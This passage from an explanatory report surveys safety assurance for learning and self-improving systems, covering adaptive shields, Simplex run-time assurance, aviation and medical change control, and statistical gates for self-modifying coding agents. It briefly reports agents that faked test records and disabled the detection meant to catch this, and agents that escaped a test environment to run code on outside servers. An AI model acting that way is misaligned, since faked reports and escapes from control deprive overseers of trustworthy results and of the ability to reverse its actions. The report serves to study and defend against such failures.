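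The method fails if none of the candidates is accurate. If the brakes really deliver 1.4, the train can discard both 1.5 and 2 and have no proved model left. The models may also leave no common safe action, for example if one requires the agent to swerve left and another right. Fulton and Platzer assume that this doesn't happen. Corsi and colleagues face the same problem when they combine shields for different safety rules. They solve it by finding the states with no common safe action and forbidding any action that could lead to them.

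### Leaving numbers open in the proof

Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with ranges of possible values. Their proof uses symbols for quantities not yet known and for their limits. The system fills in these limits from data while it runs.

In one version of the train example, a request for acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Suppose θ is 1 and engineers know only that φ is at most 0.5. A request to brake at 2 may slow the train at only 1.5, and a request to accelerate at 1 may speed it up at 1.5. The shield has to allow for both, so at 20 metres per second it requires 174.8 metres of track ahead before the train may accelerate. If measurements later show that φ is at most 0.1, the requirement falls to 137.7 metres.

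Before the system runs, engineers prove four things for all possible values of the limits:

1. The invariant implies Safe.
2. If the limits are true, each round of control and motion preserves the invariant.
3. The controller always has at least one action available.
4. Tightening a limit never makes a safe state count as unsafe.

Nobody has to repeat these proofs when the numbers change. The system can therefore loosen its own restrictions without a person's approval, but only as far as its data justify.

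### How much data justifies a looser shield

Measurements contain random errors, so the system can't be certain of a new limit. In the train example, the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. There is a one-in-a-million chance that φ is more than 4.75σ above the value estimated from one measurement.

If σ is 0.2, this margin is 0.95, which doesn't help because the engineers already know that φ is at most 0.5. Averaging n independent measurements divides the margin by √n, so 100 measurements reduce it to 0.095. If the average estimate of φ is zero, the new limit on φ is about 0.1.

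Each new limit has some probability of being wrong, so Feng and colleagues give the system a *safety budget*, the total probability of error that its designers accept. If the budget is one in a thousand and each new limit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the system can set 1,000 new limits. After that, it keeps the limits it has. The main theorem is that the whole run, however long it lasts, is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, which is 99.9 percent here. This is one way to keep the sum of a gate's error rates finite while the system continues to learn.

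In some experiments, the budget applies to each training episode instead, so the risks add up. A budget of one in ten million per episode comes to 0.04 percent over 4,000 episodes.

The agent may decide how much of its budget to use and which measurements to average, but it must do so before seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could make 100 measurements and use only the most favourable. It would then underestimate φ, and the shield would let it accelerate too close to the stopping point. The system also uses each measurement in only one control cycle, because the results of earlier measurements may have influenced where the agent went next.

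This rule matters for any system that learns to satisfy its own gate. An agent that earns more reward under a looser shield has an incentive to select evidence that favors loosening it, even if nobody designed the agent to cheat.

### Unknown slopes and what the experiments found

The unknown quantity can also vary from place to place. In another version of the example, the slope of the track affects the train's acceleration. Engineers know the smallest and largest values this effect can have anywhere, and how quickly it can change along the track. The shield starts by assuming the worst of these values everywhere, then uses measurements to find tighter limits for each place. If the effect changes by at most 0.001 per metre, using a measurement from 100 metres back adds at most 0.1 to the uncertainty. The agent must choose between a few nearby measurements and a larger number from further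 away. It learned to do this at least as well as the best fixed rule, both on irregular tracks with accurate sensors and on smoother tracks with noisy sensors.

Feng and colleagues compared agents with no shield, with a fixed shield and with an adaptive one. Each result is an average of three training runs:

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
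|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Train on smoother tracks | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

The shielded agents never crashed during or after training. The theorem predicts this for simulators that satisfy its assumptions, so the result provides little evidence about real trains. The rewards are more informative. In every task, the adaptive shield recovered at least half of the reward that agents lost with the fixed shield.

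The fixed shield can fail completely, as it does in the river task. The robot must cross a bridge at night without knowing where the bridge is, and it can see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. The fixed shield can't learn the bridge's position, so it never lets the robot cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

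In the aircraft task, the agent had to work out whether another aircraft was also following the rules for avoiding collisions. If it was, a gentler manoeuvre was enough.

The shields took up less than 15 percent of training time. KeYmaera X could complete 27 of the 32 proofs in the four case studies automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could do the other five in under an hour. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this work by building shields automatically from simulations, but their guarantee is weaker.

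Other adaptive shields use Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose starting estimate includes assumptions about the unknown quantity. Feng and colleagues argue that these assumptions are almost impossible to test. An engineer can more easily check a limit on how quickly a railway's slope changes.

### Proving that a neural network stays inside

A shield that intervenes often can interfere with a controller's work. The alternative is to prove that the controller never leaves the envelope. For neural networks, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this by proving:

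Inv → the controller monitor accepts the network's output.

Inv is the invariant, so the proof covers every state in which the envelope's guarantee applies. It concerns the network's inputs and outputs, like the earlier proof that a two-neuron network kept the warehouse robot's speed below 2. The envelope's proof deals with the motion, so the two proofs together guarantee safety for an unlimited time. Tools that analyse the network and the motion together usually give guarantees for only a few seconds.

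Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues approximate such curves with straight pieces, then check exactly whether each apparent counterexample is real. They also avoid examining the same inputs repeatedly. For their aircraft example, a simple translation could have produced up to 39 trillion verifier queries, whereas their method needed about 19,000.

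The aircraft networks have 270 neurons each and advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They are far smaller than the largest networks in the verification competition, but the proof has to cover the full range of inputs, while most competition problems concern small changes to one input. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight cases in which the other aircraft flies level, one for each piece of advice the pilot might already be following. They proved two cases safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of bad inputs.

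In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is already climbing on the network's advice when the advice changes to descend. Six seconds later, the two aircraft come dangerously close. Even the two cases that passed had counterexamples when the other aircraft was not flying level.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing winds. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. Ordinary testing had not revealed this.

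Every update to the weights would need a new proof. The aircraft analyses took up to five and a half hours each, which is too slow for a controller that changes every minute. A shield can protect such a controller immediately.

In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes combining the two. The shield protects the agent while it learns, and the monitor also supplies part of the agent's reward. For example, accelerating at 125 metres has a safety margin of 125 − 130.75 = −5.75 metres, so the agent loses reward for proposing it, even though the shield prevents the accident. After training, a verifier looks for inputs that would still take the network outside the envelope. Engineers can then retrain the network on those inputs or keep the shield active for them. Mitsch presents this as a research plan and reports no experiments.

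## How do safety-critical industries handle untrusted and changing components?

Engineers had to let software and people they couldn't verify operate dangerous machines long before anyone proved a shield correct. They developed two kinds of safeguard. *Run-time assurance* adds a trusted component that monitors the untrusted one and takes over if necessary. *Change control* requires someone to work out what a new version could affect and approve that version before it goes into use.

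### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design for run-time assurance is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It has three parts:

- An *advanced controller* performs well but is too complex to verify.
- A *fallback controller* performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
- A *decision module* lets the advanced controller run while the fallback controller could still recover, and switches before recovery becomes impossible.

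*Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents the design as a way to change control software safely while a machine is running. If an upgrade is faulty, the fallback controller takes over, and the machine performs worse for a while but stays safe.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A verified sorting program is slow, and a faster one is too complex to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program makes a mistake or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. As with SEVerA's wrappers, the result is correct whatever the untrusted program does, so that program can be replaced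 without a new proof.

A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. It is easier to check whether the fallback controller could still recover the machine after the command, so Simplex checks that instead. If recovery would still be possible, Simplex allows the command without knowing whether it is right.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

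Another way to guard against faults is to build several different versions of a component. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by Foo, summarises a 2001 paper in which Sha examined this approach. Dividing a development budget among several versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions running matters more than how much the versions differ.

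Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the advanced controller can't corrupt the fallback controller or the decision module, that both run on time, and that the fallback controller works under all the faults the engineers have assumed. The first condition is the hardest to verify for an agent that can edit its own harness, so some designs prevent the agent from editing part of it.

### When it is too late to switch

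The *recoverable set* of a fallback controller contains every state from which that controller can bring the machine to safety without violating the specification on the way. *Analysis of Control Strategies for Aircraft Flight Upset Recovery* defines the equivalent for aircraft, the "safely recoverable flight envelope". From any state in this envelope, the aircraft can return to steady horizontal flight while staying within prescribed limits.

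For the warehouse robot, the fallback controller brakes fully, and the recoverable set is v² ≤ 2bd. At 3 metres per second with b = 2, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it travels another 0.6 metres first, so the decision module must switch with at least 2.85 metres left. If it switches with 2.5 metres left, the brakes start to work with 1.9 metres left, and the robot hits the shelf at about 1.2 metres per second. This collision doesn't contradict the fallback controller's proof, which covers only runs that start inside the recoverable set.

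Changing the fallback controller also changes this set. If a replacement brakes only half as hard, to protect fragile loads, the robot needs 5.1 metres. A decision module that still switches at 2.85 metres then switches too late, even though neither it nor the advanced controller has changed.

For more complicated machines, engineers can only estimate the recoverable set. If the estimate is too large, the decision module may switch to the fallback controller too late, and if it is too small, the module switches when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the trade-off between computing time and caution. Engineers can calculate simple switching conditions in advance, which are quick to check but may be too cautious. The machine can also predict its own motion while it runs, which is more precise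 but takes computing power that a small machine may not have.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback controller doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. A robot that brakes and waits is safe, even though it gets no work done. This makes Simplex attractive for learned controllers, because nobody has to verify a second, equally capable controller.

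### Automatic recovery in fighter jets

Aviation's clearest success with run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the pilot is the untrusted component. A sharp turn in a fighter jet can make a pilot pass out or lose track of which way is up. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

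The system has little room for error. In a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll and then loses another 140 metres pulling up, the system must act at least 240 metres above the ground. Acting one second later would leave the aircraft 100 metres too low to recover.

Even so, the system waits as long as it can. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots often have good reasons to fly low, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In its first save, the system recovered the aircraft just over 500 feet above the ground, according to Air Force Magazine.

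Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. A company executive repeated those figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the aircraft saved.

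These results are strong, since each save involved an aircraft that would almost certainly have crashed. They don't give a success rate, because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Pilots can override the system, so it can't guarantee safety if a pilot does so wrongly.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

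The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement to test AI pilots. The X-62A is a modified F-16 in which both a safety system and the test pilots on board can disconnect the AI. In December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights. The 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* quotes an official as saying that the safety system let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

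In 2023, the X-62 VISTA fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft 27 times in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel programme tested stricter safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator.

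The programme shows that an independent safeguard can make frequent changes practical, which was the original purpose of Simplex. It provides less evidence about how well the safeguard would work in an emergency. The test pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the 2023 dogfights, so those flights didn't test whether they could do so in time.

ASTM International also publishes a standard for run-time assurance, F3269. The first version, in 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 version applies to aircraft systems more generally. The standard describes how to surround a complex, unverified function with trusted parts. One part checks the incoming sensor data, another monitors for danger, and a switch hands control to a recovery function. Designers can then concentrate verification on the trusted parts, but they still have to work out the recoverable set for their own aircraft.

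### The X-15 accident

Aviation engineers learned early that a flight controller can become dangerous by adjusting itself. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US military flew to the edge of space. One of the three aircraft had a self-adjusting flight control system, the Honeywell MH-96.

The system adjusted its *gain*, which is how strongly the controls respond to an error. In a simplified model, a controller with gain k uses control surfaces of effectiveness g, and each correction multiplies the error by

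1 − kg.

In thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, g might be 0.5. A gain of 2 then removes the whole error in one step. If the aircraft descends into denser air and g rises to 1.5, the same gain multiplies the error by −2, so each correction overshoots and doubles the size of the error. The controller must reduce its gain as the air gets denser.

The MH-96 adjusted its gain without measuring the air, raising it until the controls began to oscillate slightly and then lowering it a little. It had already flown more than 60 times.

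On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance early in the flight degraded the controls. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the aircraft turn off course near the top of its climb, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin at about 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down and diving. The control system then began a sustained oscillation that stopped it from reducing its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft pitched up and down with forces above 15 times gravity and broke apart at about 62,000 feet, killing Adams.

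The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, so the adaptive system did not start the accident, but it removed a possible chance to recover. Its rule for adjusting the gain stopped working in conditions its designers had not prepared for, when the aircraft depended on it. A decision module could have helped only if it had recognised the oscillation and switched to a lower, fixed gain while the aircraft could still recover.

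### Why adaptive flight control is hard to certify

Researchers have since used Lyapunov functions like those for switched systems to prove that many adaptive controllers keep errors bounded. These proofs assume limits on how the aircraft can behave. Certifying an aircraft also requires evidence that regulators can assess.

One traditional measure is the *gain margin*, the factor by which the gain could rise before the system became unstable. In the model above, a controller with kg = 1 has a gain margin of 2, because errors stop shrinking at kg = 2. US military standards have typically required a margin of about this size. But an adaptive controller changes its own k, so a margin measured before take-off may no longer hold ten minutes later. Two flights at the same speed and height can also have different gains, depending on what happened earlier, so testers would have to cover possible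 histories as well as flight conditions.

Most aircraft avoid the problem with *gain scheduling*. Engineers calculate gains for many combinations of speed and height, store them in a table, and test them before the aircraft enters service. The controller then changes its behaviour during flight only in ways that somebody has already approved. NASA has flown neural-network controllers on a modified F-15 and adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, but both were research aircraft on which the pilot could return to conventional controls.

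### Working out what a change affects

Airliner software also changes, though much more slowly. Its main standard, DO-178C, assigns each piece of software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The more serious the possible failure, the more evidence developers must provide. For critical software, people other than the developers must do some of the checking.

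DO-178C relies on *traceability*. Developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they link every piece of code back to a requirement. When they change something, they follow these links to find what else they have to recheck, a process called *change impact analysis*.

Checking the links alone can miss side effects, so the analysis also looks at shared resources such as memory and processor time. Suppose the warehouse robot's new planner runs on the same processor as the software that decides when to brake. Even if the planner's output is safe, the planner may use more processor time than the old one, making the braking software run too late to stop the robot before the shelf. More broadly, Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions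 between components that each work as required.

Developers have much less to recheck if strict separation keeps the planner from using the braking software's memory or processor time. Sha describes an aircraft in which the autopilot meets level A while the flight guidance system that sends it commands meets only level C.

Learned components fit this process badly. Developers can't trace a particular weight in a neural network to a requirement, and retraining may change every weight. In a change impact analysis, they would then have to treat all of the network's behavior as possibly changed and retest all of it. This is possible for a yearly update but probably not for a system that retrains every night. A fixed contract around the network could protect the rest of the software from these changes.

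### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have found a way to approve some updates before they exist. A US law passed in 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again each time. The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts:

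- A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and release it. This includes the results that a version must achieve.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

For example, a plan for software that flags brain scans with signs of bleeding, so that a doctor sees them sooner, might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a separate test set and keep false alarms within a fixed limit. If a version failed, the hospital would keep the old one. To make the software detect tumours as well, the manufacturer would have to return to the FDA, because this would change what the device is for.

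Like the robot's table of speed limits, the plan restricts which successors are allowed. It also fixes the tests in advance, so nobody can choose tests afterwards to suit an update. The plan can include updates that the software installs automatically, though the FDA needs more evidence for riskier changes. Passing the tests still provides statistical evidence rather than a proof.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a high-risk AI system to go through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered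 by EU safety laws, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Rebuilding the safety argument after a change

Many industries justify the belief that a system is safe with an *assurance case*, a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the robot, the main claim is that it never hits the shelf while moving. The proof supports the smaller claim that the braking rule is correct, while measurements support the claims that the brakes deliver b and that the sensors are accurate. An assurance case can therefore include the parts of the trusted base that a proof leaves out.

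A change can make some of this evidence out of date. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2018) developed ENTRUST, a method for software that reconfigures itself, to renew the evidence automatically. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers verify a model of the controller that will make the changes. They also write most of the assurance case, leaving gaps for evidence that will be available only later.
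2. While the system runs, the controller uses measurements to update a probabilistic model of the system and its surroundings.
3. A verification tool uses this model to check which configurations would meet the requirements.
4. The controller selects one of these configurations, and the results of the check fill the gaps in the assurance case.

The main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, using no more than 120 joules of energy. Suppose one sensor is on and takes five accurate measurements per second. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle gets 25 measurements in 10 metres. If the rate falls to three per second, it gets only 15. The controller can slow the vehicle to 1.5 metres per second, which gives 20, or switch on another sensor if there is enough energy. If the controller can't find a suitable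 configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

Calinescu and colleagues tested ENTRUST on a simulated version of this vehicle and on a currency-trading system built from online services. When sensors or services degraded or failed, the software adapted and produced assurance arguments for its new configurations. These tests show that a system can renew part of its safety argument without human help, but both systems had few configurations to choose from. Three sensors allow seven useful on/off combinations, while 20 would allow more than a million. ENTRUST also keeps the controller fixed, so it doesn't cover a system that rewrites the software that controls its adaptations.

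A complete assurance case can still be wrong. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Automating safety cases would remove some clerical mistakes, but it would copy a false assumption into every new version.

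### Which AI systems fit these methods

Run-time assurance needs a safe state that the decision module can recognise in time and a fallback simple enough to verify. Approval in advance needs a limited list of changes. Some AI systems have all three, as these examples show:

| System | Safe state | Fallback | Changes to approve in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Stopped before the shelf | Full braking | New planners and speed limits |
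| Software that flags urgent scans | A doctor will read the scan | The usual waiting list | Retraining for new scanners |
| Agent that issues refunds | No money has moved | Pass the request to a person | New prompts and weights, with the same refund rules |
| Agent that freely redesigns itself | Hard to define | Pause it, if that still works | No complete list |

Even the first three are safe only in some situations. Passing a request to a person works only if somebody is available to deal with it. Stopping is safe for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight, so Auto GCAS has to fly a manoeuvre.

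Recognising danger can also be difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a self-driving car's safety monitor has to know where other vehicles are and usually needs AI to perceive them, so it may make the same mistake as the system it is supposed to check. They suggest combining different methods of perception, limiting where the car may operate, and backing up complex safeguards with simpler ones. These measures reduce, but don't remove, the need to trust the AI.

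While an agent is writing code in an isolated test environment, its developers can undo its work by deleting it and restoring an earlier version. They can't undo the effects this way once the agent has published the code, sent a message or revealed a password. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and restoring OpenAI's own files could not undo that.

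For open-ended self-improvement, a safe state might be one in which people can still stop the system and reverse its effects. Nobody knows how to measure the boundary of that set of states. The set can also shrink as the system becomes more capable, just as a faster robot needs more room to stop. If people take ten minutes to notice a problem and pause the system, a successor that does a week's work in that time may already have caused effects they can't reverse, even though the pause button works as well as before.

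A list of permitted changes would also exclude much of what makes open-ended self-improvement attractive, since the most valuable changes may be ones nobody thought of. Approving the system's method of improving itself is not enough either. Pu and colleagues argue that when this method changes, people must reassess the evaluations and safeguards for later updates.

Developers could still use part of the FDA's approach. They could let a system make any change on an approved list, and require people to review each new kind of change before adding it to the list. The system would improve quickly within the list, but the list would grow only as fast as people could review additions. A company competing to build the most capable system would have a strong incentive to shorten that review.

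## What do statistical tests guarantee where proof is out of reach?

When a system can rewrite any part of its own code, nobody can approve every possible change in advance, and most changes can't be proven to be improvements. Today's self-improving agents therefore test each new version on a set of tasks and look at its score. Statistics can turn these scores into guarantees, but only for the kinds of situations the tests covered.

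### Agents that evolve by test score

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with experiments. They started with one simple coding agent built around a fixed language model. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the log of a task that this agent failed and proposes a general improvement.
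3. The agent rewrites its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new version attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new version still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, up from 20.0 percent. In a separate run on the Polyglot programming exercises, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

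A low score makes the system less likely to build on a version, but doesn't keep that version out of the archive. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, reports that some weak versions led to important improvements in their descendants.

Later systems scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which ranks an agent by how well its descendants perform, reached 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from its attempts at two tasks at once, or from another agent's attempt at the same task. This raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent without changing the underlying model. The hyperagents built by Zhang and colleagues also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. These systems use different language models,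 so their final scores don't show which method is best.

The scores could also mislead. Some agents invented records of tests they had never run, and when the developers scored agents on avoiding this, some disabled the detection instead. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes such reward hacking as a general risk of fixed evaluation criteria, along with biased judges and benchmarks that become too easy. The paper's system can replace its evaluators only after checking the new ones against a separate source of correct answers.

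### Selection can do most of the work

Even an accurate score doesn't show that the agent is good at improving itself. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, while about 16 would be expected to do so if the choice of failure made no difference.

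He then simulated runs in which the average edit had no effect, though individual edits helped or harmed. The median best score was 51 percent, almost the same as in the real run. The real gains may still be genuine, because selection can find the edits that help, but the quality of the result then depends heavily on the selection. When the system always built on its newest working version, regardless of score, it started at 20 percent and never got above 23.3 percent.

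Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions also favors lucky ones. Suppose 80 versions are equally good, and each has a 50 percent chance of solving any given task. On 60 tasks, the best of them would typically solve about 39, or 65 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this effect by testing its strongest agents on 200 tasks. Choosing a candidate with one set of tests and confirming it with new ones is more reliable.

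### A budget for mistakes

Fresh tests make mistakes too, and if their error rate stays fixed, the chance that at least one useless change gets through keeps growing. Designers can instead set a limit on the total risk, as Feng and colleagues did for their adaptive shields. In their original version of the Statistical Gödel Machine, Wu and colleagues divided the total among successive tests. With a total of 0.05, test n may err with probability

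αₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²).

The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so these allowances add up to 0.05. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The system can therefore keep testing changes forever with at most a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a useless one.

The price is that later changes need stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simple test that runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. For a change that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, these numbers of tasks are enough for at least an 80 percent chance of acceptance:

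| Test | Allowed chance of error | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 7,900 |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 13,500 |
| 100th | 0.000003 | 18,700 |

The allowance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, but the number of tasks needed only slightly more than doubles. The size of the improvement matters more, because halving it quadruples the number of tasks. With only 200 tasks, the first change would have to raise the success rate by 31 percentage points for the formula to guarantee the same chance of acceptance. More efficient tests exist, but confirming small improvements still takes many tasks.

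### What a statistical certificate certifies

A certificate from the Statistical Gödel Machine establishes that the new version scores higher on average than the current one on a stated distribution of tasks. If every test is valid, then with 95 percent probability every accepted change raises this average. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

The guarantee also requires that developers freeze the candidate before drawing the confirmation tasks, and that the system install exactly the version they tested. Each test uses up its allowance even if it fails, so nobody may restart the count. The evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the budget are part of the trusted base, so the system can't be allowed to change them.

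Developers must also test the same thing they plan to adopt. Suppose an agent lowers its learning rate and trains a more accurate network. Testing that network can justify installing it, but doesn't show that the lower learning rate will produce better networks in future. Developers would need evidence from repeated training runs to show that.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, say, half its money on each task that the new version will do better. The money grows by half if only the new version solves the task, falls by half if only the old version does, and otherwise stays the same. The gate accepts the change if the money reaches 1/α. If the new version is no better, the money can't grow on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The first change needs about 33 units, which takes nine wins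 without a loss. The tenth needs about 3,290, which takes 20.

Such a test is *anytime-valid*, meaning the gate can check the results after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeated checks would raise the chance of a false positive in an ordinary test designed for a fixed number of tasks.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of changes to a numerical program. When the system adopted every change that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5 percent of the sequences included at least one change that was not an improvement, though some of these changes made no difference. In a small test on image classification, the gate accepted one new network and then rejected another trained from it. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but provide little evidence about its long-term error rate.

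A gate should also require improvement, not just the absence of a noticeable decline. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical prediction models, where quality gradually declined because each update was allowed to be slightly worse.

### Certificates when the agent changes its own tests

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) designs a broader system around such gates. The underlying language model stays fixed, but the agent can change its harness and a small component that chooses among written strategies. Each gate records its decision and how much of the error budget it has used.

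On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the design raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be chance. The tests left out the gate for harness edits because it would have taken too long, so they don't show whether that gate would block bad changes.

The theorems behind the gates also generally assume that tasks and evaluators don't depend on the agent. But a self-modifying agent may generate its own training data, write its own tests or change which tasks people give it. For example, if a new version is better at easy bug reports, users may start sending it harder ones. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold under such feedback. They may, but nobody has proved it.

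### A ceiling for gates that can't tell good from bad

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens studies whether a gate can keep the total risk finite while accepting an unlimited number of safe changes. This requires the sum of the false acceptance rates δₙ to stay finite while the sum of tₙ, the probability that the gate accepts a safe change at step n, grows without limit.

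Safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose a gate gives each change a score. Unsafe changes average 0 and safe ones average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. This is a *separation* of 1. If the gate accepts scores above 1.64, it lets through 5 percent of unsafe changes and 26 percent of safe ones. If the threshold is raised to 4.75, the gate lets through only one in a million unsafe changes, but also only about 87 in a million safe ones.

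With a total risk budget of 1, meaning that the δₙ add up to 1, the most safe changes such a gate can accept on average are:

| Safe changes proposed | Most accepted on average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 |

Scrivens links the two probabilities by the inequality

tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is less than 1. For a separation of 1, C is about 2.72 and β can be 2/3. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n², then tₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), and the sum of the tₙ is finite. With the 0.05 budget described earlier, this gate would accept fewer than one safe change on average, however long it ran.

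The theorem covers risks that shrink like 1/n^p, with p greater than 1. Some series that shrink more slowly also have finite sums, and the theorem does not cover them, but the ceilings in the table still apply to any finite number of changes. Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three control systems, and the ceilings for those would be even lower.

Statistical Gödel Machines avoid this ceiling by gathering more evidence. If the scores overlap only because each measurement is noisy, averaging 100 independent measurements raises the separation from 1 to 10. The gate can then accept almost every safe change at the same risk. But repeating the measurements doesn't help if a safe and an unsafe change produce the same results on every test.

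### Checking how far the weights have moved

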